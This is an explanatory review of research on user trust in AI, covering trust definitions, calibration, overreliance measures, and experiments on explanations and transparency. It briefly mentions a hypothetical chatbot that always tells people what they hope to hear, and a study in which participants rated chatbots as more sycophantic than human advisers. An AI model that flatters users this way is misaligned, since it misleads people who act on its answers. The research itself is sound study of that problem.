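# User trust in AI: what research on human-computer interaction has found about explanations, transparency, reliability, tangibility and immediacy

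## What trust in AI means and which features of a system are thought to build it

Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems, includes research on user trust in artificial intelligence (AI). This research centres on ordinary situations in which someone must decide whether to act on an AI's answer without being sure it is right. For example, a tenant who is about to move out asks a chatbot whether she may skip the last month's rent and let her landlord keep the deposit instead. The chatbot says yes and cites a statute. She can look up the statute, but she has no legal training, her city may have its own rule, and a lawyer would cost more than she wants to spend. Acting on the answer would save her from chasing her landlord for the money if it is right, but she may owe the rent and a penalty if it is wrong.

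A user's trust in a chatbot depends partly on a judgement about what it can do and partly on how using it feels. Researchers have tried to find out which features of a system change that judgement or feeling, and whether people then make better decisions. Much of their vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from studies of trust between colleagues and of operators who supervise autopilots and factory controls.

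### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

Studies of trust in AI most often start with a definition from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to that person, even when the person cannot monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A tenant who relies on a chatbot's advice could lose a month's rent, while someone who asks it for a limerick has little need to trust it because nothing is at stake.

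The definition also separates trust from predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, so they keep bad news to themselves. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that always tells people what they hope to hear is predictable, but the tenant would be foolish to risk her rent on its answers. Trust also depends on the task, so Mayer and colleagues would follow the question "Do you trust them?" with "trust them to do what?" A person may trust a colleague to do a technical analysis but not to phone an important customer.

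Researchers disagree about whether a definition of trust made for coworkers fits software. Mayer and colleagues restrict theirs to trust in an identifiable party that a person perceives as acting with a will of its own. For example, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party in the relationship. An AI system might seem to lack a will in the same way. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that measured trust in AI by questionnaire and reports both sides. Some researchers hold that technology has neither will nor moral agency, and replace the human qualities with technical ones: whether the system has the functions the user needs, whether it works consistently, and whether it helps. Others point out that people treat computers as social actors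 regardless of whether computers have these traits. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the finding that software using phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant users, while more tentative software tends to appeal to submissive ones.

The word "perceives" in the original restriction supports the second camp, since a user can perceive a will where there is none. Many researchers have carried the definition over to AI. Thirteen of the 45 studies that Aquilino and colleagues examined started from it, and another thirteen gave no clear definition, so two studies of "trust in AI" may not be about the same thing.

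### Cognitive and emotional trust

A person can be willing to depend on someone for two different reasons. Cognitive trust rests on a judgement that the other person is competent and dependable, while emotional trust (McAllister's term is "affect-based") rests on feelings such as liking, comfort and closeness. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, measured both by having 194 managers and professionals rate statements about particular colleagues. The statements on cognitive trust concerned the colleague's competence, track record and careful work. Those on emotional trust concerned whether the two could talk freely about difficulties at work and whether they would feel a loss if one of them moved away.

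People can easily have cognitive trust in an AI system without emotional trust, or the reverse. A driver who finds a navigation app's voice grating may still follow it through an unfamiliar city because its directions have always got her to her destination. She has cognitive trust but hardly any emotional trust. Another person may chat with a companion app every evening, feel at ease with it and tell it things he tells nobody else, while knowing that it gets facts wrong. His emotional trust without cognitive trust becomes dangerous when he asks the app about his medication.

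McAllister expected emotional trust to grow out of cognitive trust, since people want to see some dependability before they become emotionally attached to a colleague. But he also argued that emotional trust can persist after the cognitive trust it grew from has gone. Once people have concluded that a colleague cares about them, they explain lapses away, sometimes in advance. If the same holds for AI, a user who has grown fond of an assistant may keep following its advice after repeated mistakes that would have made someone without that attachment stop.

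The two kinds of trust may be less separate than the popularity of the distinction suggests. In McAllister's data they correlated at .63, so they shared about 40% of their variance, although his statistical model fit better with two kinds of trust than with one. Legood and colleagues (2023) concluded from a critical review and meta-analysis that researchers should stop using his definitions and scales for emotional trust, because these do not adequately separate feeling from judgement. The idea is also difficult to apply to AI, where emotional trust covers only the user's side of the relationship. McAllister meant care that goes both ways, whereas Aquilino and colleagues describe a user's bond with an AI as "parasocial", meaning one-sided, like a viewer's attachment to a television presenter.

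### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a state of the user. A system is trustworthy if trusting it would be justified, whether or not anyone does. Reliance is the user's behavior, such as when a tenant withholds rent on a chatbot's advice.

Mayer and colleagues break trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Their model concerns how people perceive these qualities, and those perceptions can be wrong. For machines, Lee and See translate the three into performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). This places benevolence with the makers instead of the machine, which resolves much of the worry that machines have no will. A user may reasonably ask whether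 the company behind a chatbot wants her to get a correct answer or only to keep using it.

Lee and See add that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of the three. If a user trusts a system only because its answers have been correct so far, the first bad answer leaves little reason to keep trusting it. A user who also understands how the system works may see why it failed in that case and would not fail in others.

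Trust is distinct from reliance, and the difference matters for nearly every experiment in this field. According to Mayer and colleagues, a person weighs trust against the risk in a situation and acts only if the trust is greater. A tenant who trusts a chatbot equally on two occasions might therefore rely on its advice when a ten-dollar late fee is at stake, but not when a month's rent is. Lee and See add that an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Confidence in one's own skill also affects reliance. For these reasons, Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude, which is further removed from action than the "willingness" described by Mayer and colleagues. Both accounts imply that researchers cannot infer a person's trust directly from their behaviour, or predict their behaviour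 from trust alone.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the system's capability. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

People can trust automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the resulting failures misuse, which is relying on automation where one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that could have done the job. Misuse contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, when its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See, who follow Parasuraman and Riley's terms, describe disuse in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic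 controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) apply the same distinction to self-driving cars, noting that a driver who distrusts the car keeps hold of the wheel even where the automation would drive more safely, while a driver who overtrusts it endangers everyone on the road.

Misuse, disuse and their opposite, appropriate reliance, describe behaviour. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and is the part of misuse that experimenters can count most directly.

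A user's trust can be about right on average and still be a poor guide to when to rely on a system. Lee and See therefore add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A user who trusts a system that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment. A tenant's chatbot might be reliable on national housing law but not on her city's ordinances, or reliable only until the city council changes the rules. If she trusts it moderately on everything, she will rely on it too much for local questions and too little for national ones.

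### Five features and three forms of AI

*Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Glikson and Woolley, 2020) is the most influential account of what a designer could change to affect trust. It reviews some twenty years of experiments and surveys from several disciplines and organises the evidence around five features.

- *Tangibility* is the degree to which people can perceive the AI. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into chair legs is highly tangible, and a spam filter is hardly tangible at all.
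- *Transparency* is the degree to which users can see how a system works, how accurate it is, or that it is in use at all. A weather app that gives a 70% chance of rain is more transparent than one that shows a picture of a cloud. An explanation is one form of transparency: it tells the user why the system produced an output or why the output is correct, as when a streaming service recommends a film "because you watched" another.
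- *Reliability* means doing the expected thing correctly and consistently over time. A spelling checker that catches the same mistake on every page has it.
- *Immediacy behaviours* are acts that create a sense of closeness, such as responsiveness, personalisation, active listening and offering help unasked. A bank's chatbot shows them when it replies at once, uses the customer's name, and offers to block a lost card before the customer has thought of it.
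- *Anthropomorphism* is seeing human qualities in a system, or designing it so that people do. Voice assistants with a first name and a human-sounding voice are the household case.

Glikson and Woolley count an AI's form, along with how capable it is, among the important influences on how trust develops. They distinguish three forms. Robotic AI has a physical body. Virtual AI has no body but has its own identity, like a chatbot or a character on a screen. Embedded AI works inside another product, such as a search engine or a map, and users may not know it is there. The same software could answer a tenant's question through a robot at a housing office counter, a chatbot, or a line of small print in a rent-payment app.

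Their main claim is that tangibility, transparency, reliability and immediacy behaviours play an important part in building cognitive trust, while anthropomorphism matters specifically for emotional trust.

It is surprising at first that immediacy behaviours, such as listening and offering help, are among the features thought to build cognitive trust in AI, since they sound like ways to be liked. Among the managers McAllister studied, colleagues who took time to listen and took a personal interest earned more emotional trust, with no sign of a link to cognitive trust. Perhaps people take a quick, attentive reply from a machine as evidence that it works well, but would take the same reply from a colleague as kindness.

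Surprisingly, how dependably colleagues did their jobs did not predict cognitive trust in them in McAllister's data. This result deserves little weight, though, because the colleagues rated their own dependability and nearly all rated it highly (the average was 6.2 out of 7). Experiments with machines can test the effect of reliability much better, because the experimenter can set the machine's error rate directly.

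Aquilino and colleagues hypothesize that which kind of trust matters most also depends on the stakes. They expect cognitive trust to dominate where a mistake could injure someone, as with medical AI or self-driving cars, and emotional trust to become more important with human-like systems that people use every day.

### Why more trust is not a goal in itself

Glikson and Woolley's claim is about what builds trust. It would be fair to read it as a list of things to add to a product only if the system were never wrong, because raising trust in a system that makes mistakes can leave people better or worse off.

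Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 80 of the 100 without knowing which to doubt. On average, she will accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right ones. If a redesign makes the system friendlier and she comes to trust it enough to accept everything, she gains those 16 right answers but also accepts 4 more wrong ones. This is an improvement if the answers are film recommendations, but the redesign has harmed her if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, as it well might with drug interactions.

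A different redesign might leave her accepting 80 answers, as before, but help her pick the 80 correct ones. Her overreliance would fall from 16 cases to none, but a study that recorded only how much she trusted the system, or how often she followed it, might find no effect.

People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily use it carelessly. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues (1993) in which people who scored as complacent about automation on a questionnaire caught 53.4% of its failures under one condition, compared with 18.7% for less complacent people. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. They advise designers to aim for appropriate reliance by giving users information about a system's performance, process and purpose, and they warn that users must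 also be able to take this information in. For example, a tenant cannot make good use of a statute cited by a chatbot if she cannot tell whether it applies to her lease.

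## How researchers measure trust, and why questionnaires and behaviour can disagree

Researchers measure trust in AI mainly by asking people how much they trust a system or by observing what they do with its answers. The two methods can give different results for the same person in the same session, because people can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Measures of behaviour can also differ from one another, because some count how often a user follows the system and others count how often the user was right to follow it.

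### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire lists statements about a system. People rate how much they agree with each one, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher averages the ratings into a score.

One of the oldest questionnaires still in wide use comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) and measures trust in automation of any kind. Five of its twelve statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and most of the others express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers often reverse the scores on the distrust statements and average all twelve, which treats distrust as simply a lack of trust. But a user might reasonably agree both that a chatbot is dependable and that she is wary of it. New users who disagree with the statement "I am familiar with the system" also get a lower trust score just for being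 new.

Hoffman and colleagues (2023) wrote a shorter questionnaire for explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs. Its eight statements cover topics such as predictability, speed and whether the tool does better than a novice. One includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Almost every real system makes mistakes, so a perfect score on this questionnaire would be a sign of overtrust. Trust questionnaires in general measure how much someone trusts a system, but researchers need separate information about the system to judge whether that is too much.

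A questionnaire needs statements about both cognitive and emotional trust to tell them apart. The human-computer trust scale by Madsen and Gregor (2000) has 25 statements in five groups. Three groups cover users' judgements of whether the system is reliable, technically competent and understandable. The other two cover faith in the system and personal attachment to it. One attachment statement asks whether the user would feel a sense of loss if the system became unavailable, much as McAllister had asked managers about losing a colleague.

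Some researchers ask a single question instead, such as "How much do you trust this system?" Answering takes a few seconds, so they can repeat the question after every answer the system gives and track changes in trust. But one careless reading can spoil the measurement, and a single number cannot show whether the person had competence or comfort in mind. For reasons like these, Aquilino and colleagues left single-question studies out of their review.

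Their results show that the field measures cognitive trust more often than emotional trust. Of the 45 studies, 43 asked about at least one cognitive quality, such as competence, while 24 asked about an emotional one. The count of 24 may be too high, because Aquilino and colleagues classed benevolence as emotional, though they concede that people can also judge it rationally. For example, a user might read a company's privacy policy and conclude that the company means well, without feeling any warmth towards its chatbot. Four studies defined trust as partly emotional but measured only the cognitive side.

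The review also found that participants completed a task with an AI system before filling in the questionnaire in only 13 of the 45 studies. In 14 they recalled a system they had used before, in nine they read a story and imagined themselves in it, and in another nine they answered about AI in general. A person who answers about "AI" may be thinking of a smart speaker, a chatbot or a film. The review covers journal articles published before December 2023 and leaves out conference papers, where much research on human-computer interaction appears, so the proportions may differ there.

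### Measures of reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, which is the share of a user's final answers that match the AI's:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's / all final answers

How often users agree with an AI is easy to measure, but it counts coincidental agreement as reliance. Suppose a task has two possible answers per question, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a user working alone is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the user will agree with the AI on 62% of the questions without looking at its advice.

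The switch rate removes these coincidences. The user first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer and may change her own. The researcher looks only at the questions on which the two disagreed at first:

switch rate = changes to the AI's answer / cases of initial disagreement

This method requires users to answer before they see the AI's answer, which may affect the result. Someone who has already thought a question through may be harder to sway than someone who sees the AI's answer straight away, as most users of real products do.

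When the answer is a number, such as a price or a sum to invest, researchers can measure how far the user moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If a user first estimates 40, the AI advises 80 and she settles on 60, she has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it. An average of 0.5 might come from a group in which everyone split the difference, or from one in which half ignored the advice and half adopted it. The measure can also give extreme or undefined values when the advice is close to the first estimate. A user who starts at 79, is advised 80 and moves to 75 has a weight of −4, and if she had started at 80, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers usually drop such cases or cut the values off at 0 and 1.

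None of these three measures shows whether following the advice was a good idea. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore calculate two rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases in which the user was initially wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers the user kept / cases in which the user was initially right and the AI wrong

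Suppose a user starts out wrong on 20 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 12 of them (60%). On another 10 questions, she starts out right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 7 (70%). Perfectly appropriate reliance would make both rates 100%. If she began following the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, the first rate would rise and the second would fall, which her overall switch rate alone would not show.

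Another measure, called "false trust", starts from the answers a user accepted:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Despite its name, false trust measures overreliance rather than an attitude. It also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. A user who accepts everything the AI suggests has a false trust of 20% with a system that is right 80% of the time and 50% with one that is right half the time, even though she behaves the same way with both.

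### How one change can help with one system and harm with another

Suppose a user accepts or rejects an AI's answers to two-choice questions. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 90% and 65%.

If the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100, she accepts 64 of its right answers without the explanation. She also rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives her the right answer each time because there are only two options. That makes 74 correct. With the explanation, she accepts 72 right answers and rejects 7 wrong ones, which makes 79. If the AI is right only half the time, the same rates of acceptance and rejection give 40 + 25 = 65 correct without the explanation and 45 + 17.5 = 62.5 with it.

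| | AI right 80% of the time, no explanation | AI right 80% of the time, explanation | AI right 50% of the time, no explanation | AI right 50% of the time, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 74% | 85% | 65% | 77.5% |
| User's accuracy | 74% | 79% | 65% | 62.5% |
| False trust | 13.5% | 15.3% | 38.5% | 41.9% |

The explanation has the same effect on the user's behaviour in both cases, but whether it helps depends on how accurate the AI is. It gains her 10 points on questions the AI gets right and loses her 15 on questions it gets wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than 60% of the time (15/25). An experimenter might therefore recommend the explanation after testing it with a good model but warn against it after testing it with a poor one, even though participants reacted the same way in both tests.

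Whether an explanation seems to make people better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones depends on which measure the researcher chose. In this example, the gap between the user's two acceptance rates shrank from 30 points to 25, which suggests she got worse. But psychologists often use a different measure, d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. It assumes that the user has a noisy impression of how good each answer is and accepts the answers above some threshold. d′ measures the quality of her impressions separately from the height of her threshold, and here it rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90. By that measure, the explanation mostly lowered her threshold, and if anything she could tell the answers apart a little better.

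### Separating how often people rely from when they rely

In the same example, the user with the explanation and the better AI gets 79 questions right. She would have got 80 by accepting every answer, so it seems she should follow the AI more. But 13 of her 21 mistakes come from accepting wrong answers and only 8 from rejecting right ones, which makes it seem that she should follow it less.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to this contradiction in published experiments and blame the usual definition of appropriate reliance. That definition does not separate people who follow the AI too often or too rarely overall from people who follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions. It also depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, which people could not know when they decided. If a user and an AI were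 about equally likely to be right, siding with the wrong one is mostly bad luck.

Their alternative compares a real person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever of the two answers is likely to give the better result. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-choice questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them.

- Always siding with the AI would give 60 correct answers. This is the baseline: the better of always trusting the AI and always trusting oneself.
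- Suppose the questions contain enough information for the ideal decision-maker to get all 100 right. This is the benchmark, and the room for improvement over the baseline is 40.
- The real person sides with the AI on 70 questions and gets 66 right.
- An ideal decision-maker who also had to side with the AI 70 times would pick the 60 questions on which it was right and 10 others, and get 90 right.

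The person falls 34 answers short of the benchmark. Siding with the AI too often accounts for 10 of them, and choosing the wrong questions on which to side with it accounts for 24. Guo and colleagues divide both by the room for improvement:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's own reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's own reliance level − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

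Here the reliance loss is 10/40, or 0.25, and the discrimination loss is 24/40, or 0.6. Telling the person that the AI is right 60% of the time might fix the reliance loss, but fixing the discrimination loss calls for information that helps her recognise which questions the AI gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. They found that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain very little from consulting the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown a person and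 an AI doing better together than the AI alone.

To use the framework, a researcher needs each person's answer before the advice and an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could have done. That estimate is difficult when every question is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound, which assumes the ideal decision-maker could tell in each case whether the person or the AI would be right. This probably makes real people look worse at discriminating than they are, but the conclusions held when the researchers grouped similar cases to get a lower bound.

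### When people say one thing and do another

PaperTrail, an interface for asking questions about scientific papers, lowered people's stated trust without a detectable change in their reliance (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026). It splits the answer of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) into separate claims and shows which claims the papers support, which they don't, and which of the papers' own claims the answer left out. The comparison interface had ordinary source citations, which let users click a highlighted sentence to see the passage behind it.

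The 26 participants were researchers and engineers at NASA. Each used both interfaces, in random order, to edit drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against imagined reviewers. After each task they filled in the questionnaire by Hoffman and colleagues, with instructions to rate the language model rather than the interface. Average trust was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a drop of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.44).

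To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many words each participant inserted, deleted or replaced, ignoring very common words:

reliance = 1 − word edits / number of words in the longer version

A score of 1 means that the participant left the draft unchanged. Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly, averaging 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations. People who trusted the model more also edited less when they had ordinary citations (a correlation of .57), but this correlation was close to zero with PaperTrail.

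The participants' comments suggest why they did not act on their doubts. They had about 20 minutes for each task, the system was slow, and over half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they did not believe everything the AI said but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, so it may have given them reasons to rewrite the text while using up the time they needed to do it.

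The result is weaker than it looks. With 26 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on reliance as large as the one it found on trust. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, among them people who had rushed through without using either interface's features. Such exclusions are normal, but the people who rush may be the ones who rely on AI the most in ordinary work. Counting edits is also a poor way to judge whether reliance was appropriate. A researcher who checks every claim and corrects the one wrong figure gets almost the same score as one who never reads the draft, and someone who rewrites accurate sentences for style appears to rely on the model much less than either.

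The questionnaire result is also open to doubt because of demand effects, in which participants guess what researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. These participants answered the same trust questions three times, once before the tasks and once after each interface. One interface marked claims as unsupported, so they could easily have guessed that it was meant to make them more cautious. A demand effect can easily move a rating by half a point but is less likely to make someone rewrite 300 words, so it could produce this kind of gap between attitude and behaviour. Still, the drop in trust may be genuine, since PaperTrail showed people problems that ordinary citations leave hidden.

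In experiments on financial advice, people's preference for human advisers had little bearing on whose advice they used. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), reports on three such experiments by the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, with more than 1,250 people in total. Participants first said whether they would rather get advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then decided how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount. Their choices won or lost them real money. They adjusted the amount about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they gave the AI's advice no less weight.

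A conference poster, Musso (2023), *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, gives more detail on two experiments of this design, with 138 and 578 people. They may be two of the three, so they do not count as separate confirmation. The average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for humans), so participants leaned only slightly towards humans on average. The average weight of advice in the smaller experiment was 0.43, with no difference between the two kinds of adviser. People with strong preferences did take more advice from the kind of adviser they favoured, but how much people intended to use the advice predicted their behaviour better than which adviser they preferred.

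Stated preferences and behaviour may differ partly because choosing a preferred adviser requires a comparison, while someone given a single piece of advice only has to decide whether it seems sensible. Participants also could not choose their adviser, the step at which a preference would matter most. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes AI can avoid its advice altogether by not asking for it. The experiments also leave open whether people should have taken the advice, because, as Antipov notes, Musso and Kappes did not test how accurate or profitable it was.

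The gap also appears outside finance, where ratings can favour either human or AI advisers without predicting which will have more influence. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday moral dilemmas. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as much. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a decision about donating money with a chatbot or another person, or made it without advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

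### What participants have to lose

Donations and investments at least have consequences, which many studies of trust in AI lack. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, a participant who loses nothing by following a wrong answer shows little trust. The NASA researchers were volunteers, and nobody was going to publish the drafts they edited. People who read a story about a medical AI and imagine themselves as the patient risk even less.

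It is hard to say whether low stakes raise or lower reliance overall. They can raise it because accepting an answer is quick and a mistake has no consequences. A tenant with a month's rent at risk might spend an evening looking up the statute her chatbot cited, while a participant who earns the same fee for careful and careless work has little reason to check the answer. Low stakes can also lower reliance. Someone solving puzzles for fun may enjoy working them out alone, but would gladly take the AI's help if her job depended on the answers.

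Paying people for correct answers makes laboratory decisions more like real ones. It also lets researchers penalise some mistakes more than others, for example by deducting more money for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one. The worked example above treated these two mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer cost twice as much as rejecting a right one, the explanation would do more good than harm only if the AI was right more than 75% of the time, instead of 60%.

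## Experiments on explanations from prediction and recommendation systems

Before chatbots became common, experiments on explanations mostly used AI systems that did one narrow job, such as predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan or recommending a camera. Such a system produces a label, a number or a product name, so its designers have to add any explanation separately. The designers hoped that users who saw the reasons for an answer would follow the good answers and catch the bad ones. Researchers have often found that explanations raise trust in a system, but much less evidence that they help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

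### What users were shown

This table shows the forms that explanations took. The first four could accompany an AI's advice to reject a loan application, and the last two suit text and images.

| Form of explanation | What a user might see |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | A bar chart in which the applicant's debts count heavily against the loan and a steady job counts slightly in its favour |
| Similar cases | Three earlier applicants with much the same finances, two of whom failed to repay |
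| Rule | "Reject if debts exceed half of yearly income" |
| Counterfactual | "With $5,000 more in yearly income, the AI would have advised approval" |
| Highlighted words | A film review in which colour marks the words that most influenced the AI's rating |
| Heatmap | An X-ray with a red patch over the area that most influenced the diagnosis |

Software can calculate feature weights without anyone understanding how the model works internally. It varies the inputs, such as a car's mileage or the words in a review, and records how the prediction changes. The weights only approximate what the model does, and Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that they can be incomplete or even misleading. Most experiments have still used explanations of this kind, and far fewer have used rules or counterfactuals, as Cau and Spano (2025) note in *Exploring the impact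 of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*.

*Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce* (Wang and Benbasat, 2007) studied a program that asked online shoppers what they needed and then suggested digital cameras. Its "how" explanations showed how a shopper's answers led to the suggested cameras. Its "why" explanations gave the purpose of each question, so a shopper might learn that the program asked about her hobbies because sports photographs need a faster camera. Other explanations pointed out trade-offs, such as paying more for more features.

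These explanations affected different parts of trustworthiness, as Mayer and colleagues divide it. "How" explanations raised shoppers' belief in the program's competence and benevolence, "why" explanations raised belief in its benevolence, and explanations of trade-offs raised belief in its integrity. It makes sense that a shopper who learns why a program asks for her budget would worry less that it will steer her to the most expensive camera. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2016) later treated explanations as a "rational appeal", in contrast to the social appeal of a human-like design, and found that they could raise cognitive trust. Experiments like these measure what people believe about a program but cannot show whether they were right to follow it, because a camera recommendation cannot be correct in the way a diagnosis can.

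### Four routes from an explanation to trust

If an AI advises a loan officer to reject an application and gives a list of reasons, the list could change her trust in at least four ways.

- *Understanding.* She learns how the system works and trusts it more or less depending on whether its method seems sensible.
- *Checking.* She uses the reasons to test this particular answer. For example, she notices that the AI counted a debt the applicant has already paid off.
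- *A sign of competence.* She barely reads the reasons, but assumes that a system able to give them must know what it is doing.
- *Overload.* She finds the list long or confusing, and either trusts the system less or stops thinking about it and accepts the advice.

Any of the first three might lead to the same score on a trust questionnaire, but they affect her decisions differently. If she takes the list as a sign of competence, she will accept more of the AI's advice, right or wrong. Understanding could help her recognise the kinds of applicants the system judges badly, but she can find out that a particular answer is wrong only by checking it.

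### Understanding

Explanations can make people feel that they understand a system better. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared graphical explanations with the same graphics plus text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding and perceived trust, and the increase in perceived understanding statistically accounted for at least some of the increase in trust. But both measures were ratings, and people can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do next. Someone who likes an interface may also rate it highly on every question.

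Better understanding can also give people reasons for doubt. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts with news headlines. Labels attributed the fact-checking to either an AI or humans. Some participants saw a reference to information that contradicted the post, others saw a note that its wording was suspicious, and the rest saw no explanation.

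In *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026), participants understood the explanations based on evidence better than those based on wording. But the evidence-based explanations were also more likely to bring to mind the stereotype that machines lack human judgement. Both this stereotype and the stereotype that machines are more objective and precise than people predicted how much participants trusted the fact-checker. The two offset each other, so participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Perhaps readers see flagging odd phrasing as a suitable job for a machine, like checking spelling, but see comparing sources as a journalist's job.

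That doubt may be misplaced. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, told McVerry that AI can sift evidence from many sources much more efficiently than people can, "despite what people think". Users can therefore correctly understand from an explanation what a system does and still have an outdated idea of how well it works.

People's loyalties also affect how they judge a fact-checker. *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) tested fact-checks of a political influencer's post in an experiment with 526 people. Information about the fact-checking process reduced the gap between partisan groups in how credible they found the fact-checker. Saying that an AI had done the fact-check did not make the fact-check more effective, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective.

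An explanation can also improve decisions even if people find it hard to understand. Cau and Spano had 288 people decide on eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI that gave no explanation, or with one that gave similar cases, feature weights, rules or counterfactuals. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand, but were more accurate overall with them. When the AI was right, people with counterfactuals relied on it more and found the task less mentally demanding. Feature weights did not increase accuracy compared with the other kinds of AI help.

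The evidence does not yet justify switching to counterfactuals. Their reported benefits were clearest when the AI was right, when anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Experiments on other tasks also give conflicting results about which form of explanation is safest. Cau and Spano report that feature weights tended to increase overreliance in an income-prediction experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023). In their own stock-trading experiment, showing similar cases led to more overreliance than feature weights or rules when the AI was confident.

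### Overload

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on giving people too much information. The 103 participants were students in an online course who graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades, because some students mark more harshly or carelessly than others. Each participant saw the final grade alone, the grade with an explanation of how the software had calculated it, or the grade and explanation plus the raw scores from the other students.

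Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the grading less if they saw only the grade. Explaining the grading procedure restored their trust, but adding the raw scores lowered it again. Among students who got about the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference. This suggests that people look for reasons mainly when a result disappoints them, so a designer who tests an explanation only on satisfied users could wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

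It is less clear that the raw scores lowered trust by overloading students, since a handful of scores is not much to read. Students may instead have understood the scores and found sensible reasons to doubt the final grade. A disappointed student could have seen that her graders disagreed, or that most of them had given her more than the final grade. The experiment was also small, with an average of 34 students per version before separating the disappointed ones from the rest.

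Designers often try to prevent overload by leaving out information. Matschak and colleagues, for example, limited the number of features in their charts. But this can keep users from finding a mistake when they check an answer, because the mistake may be in an omitted feature.

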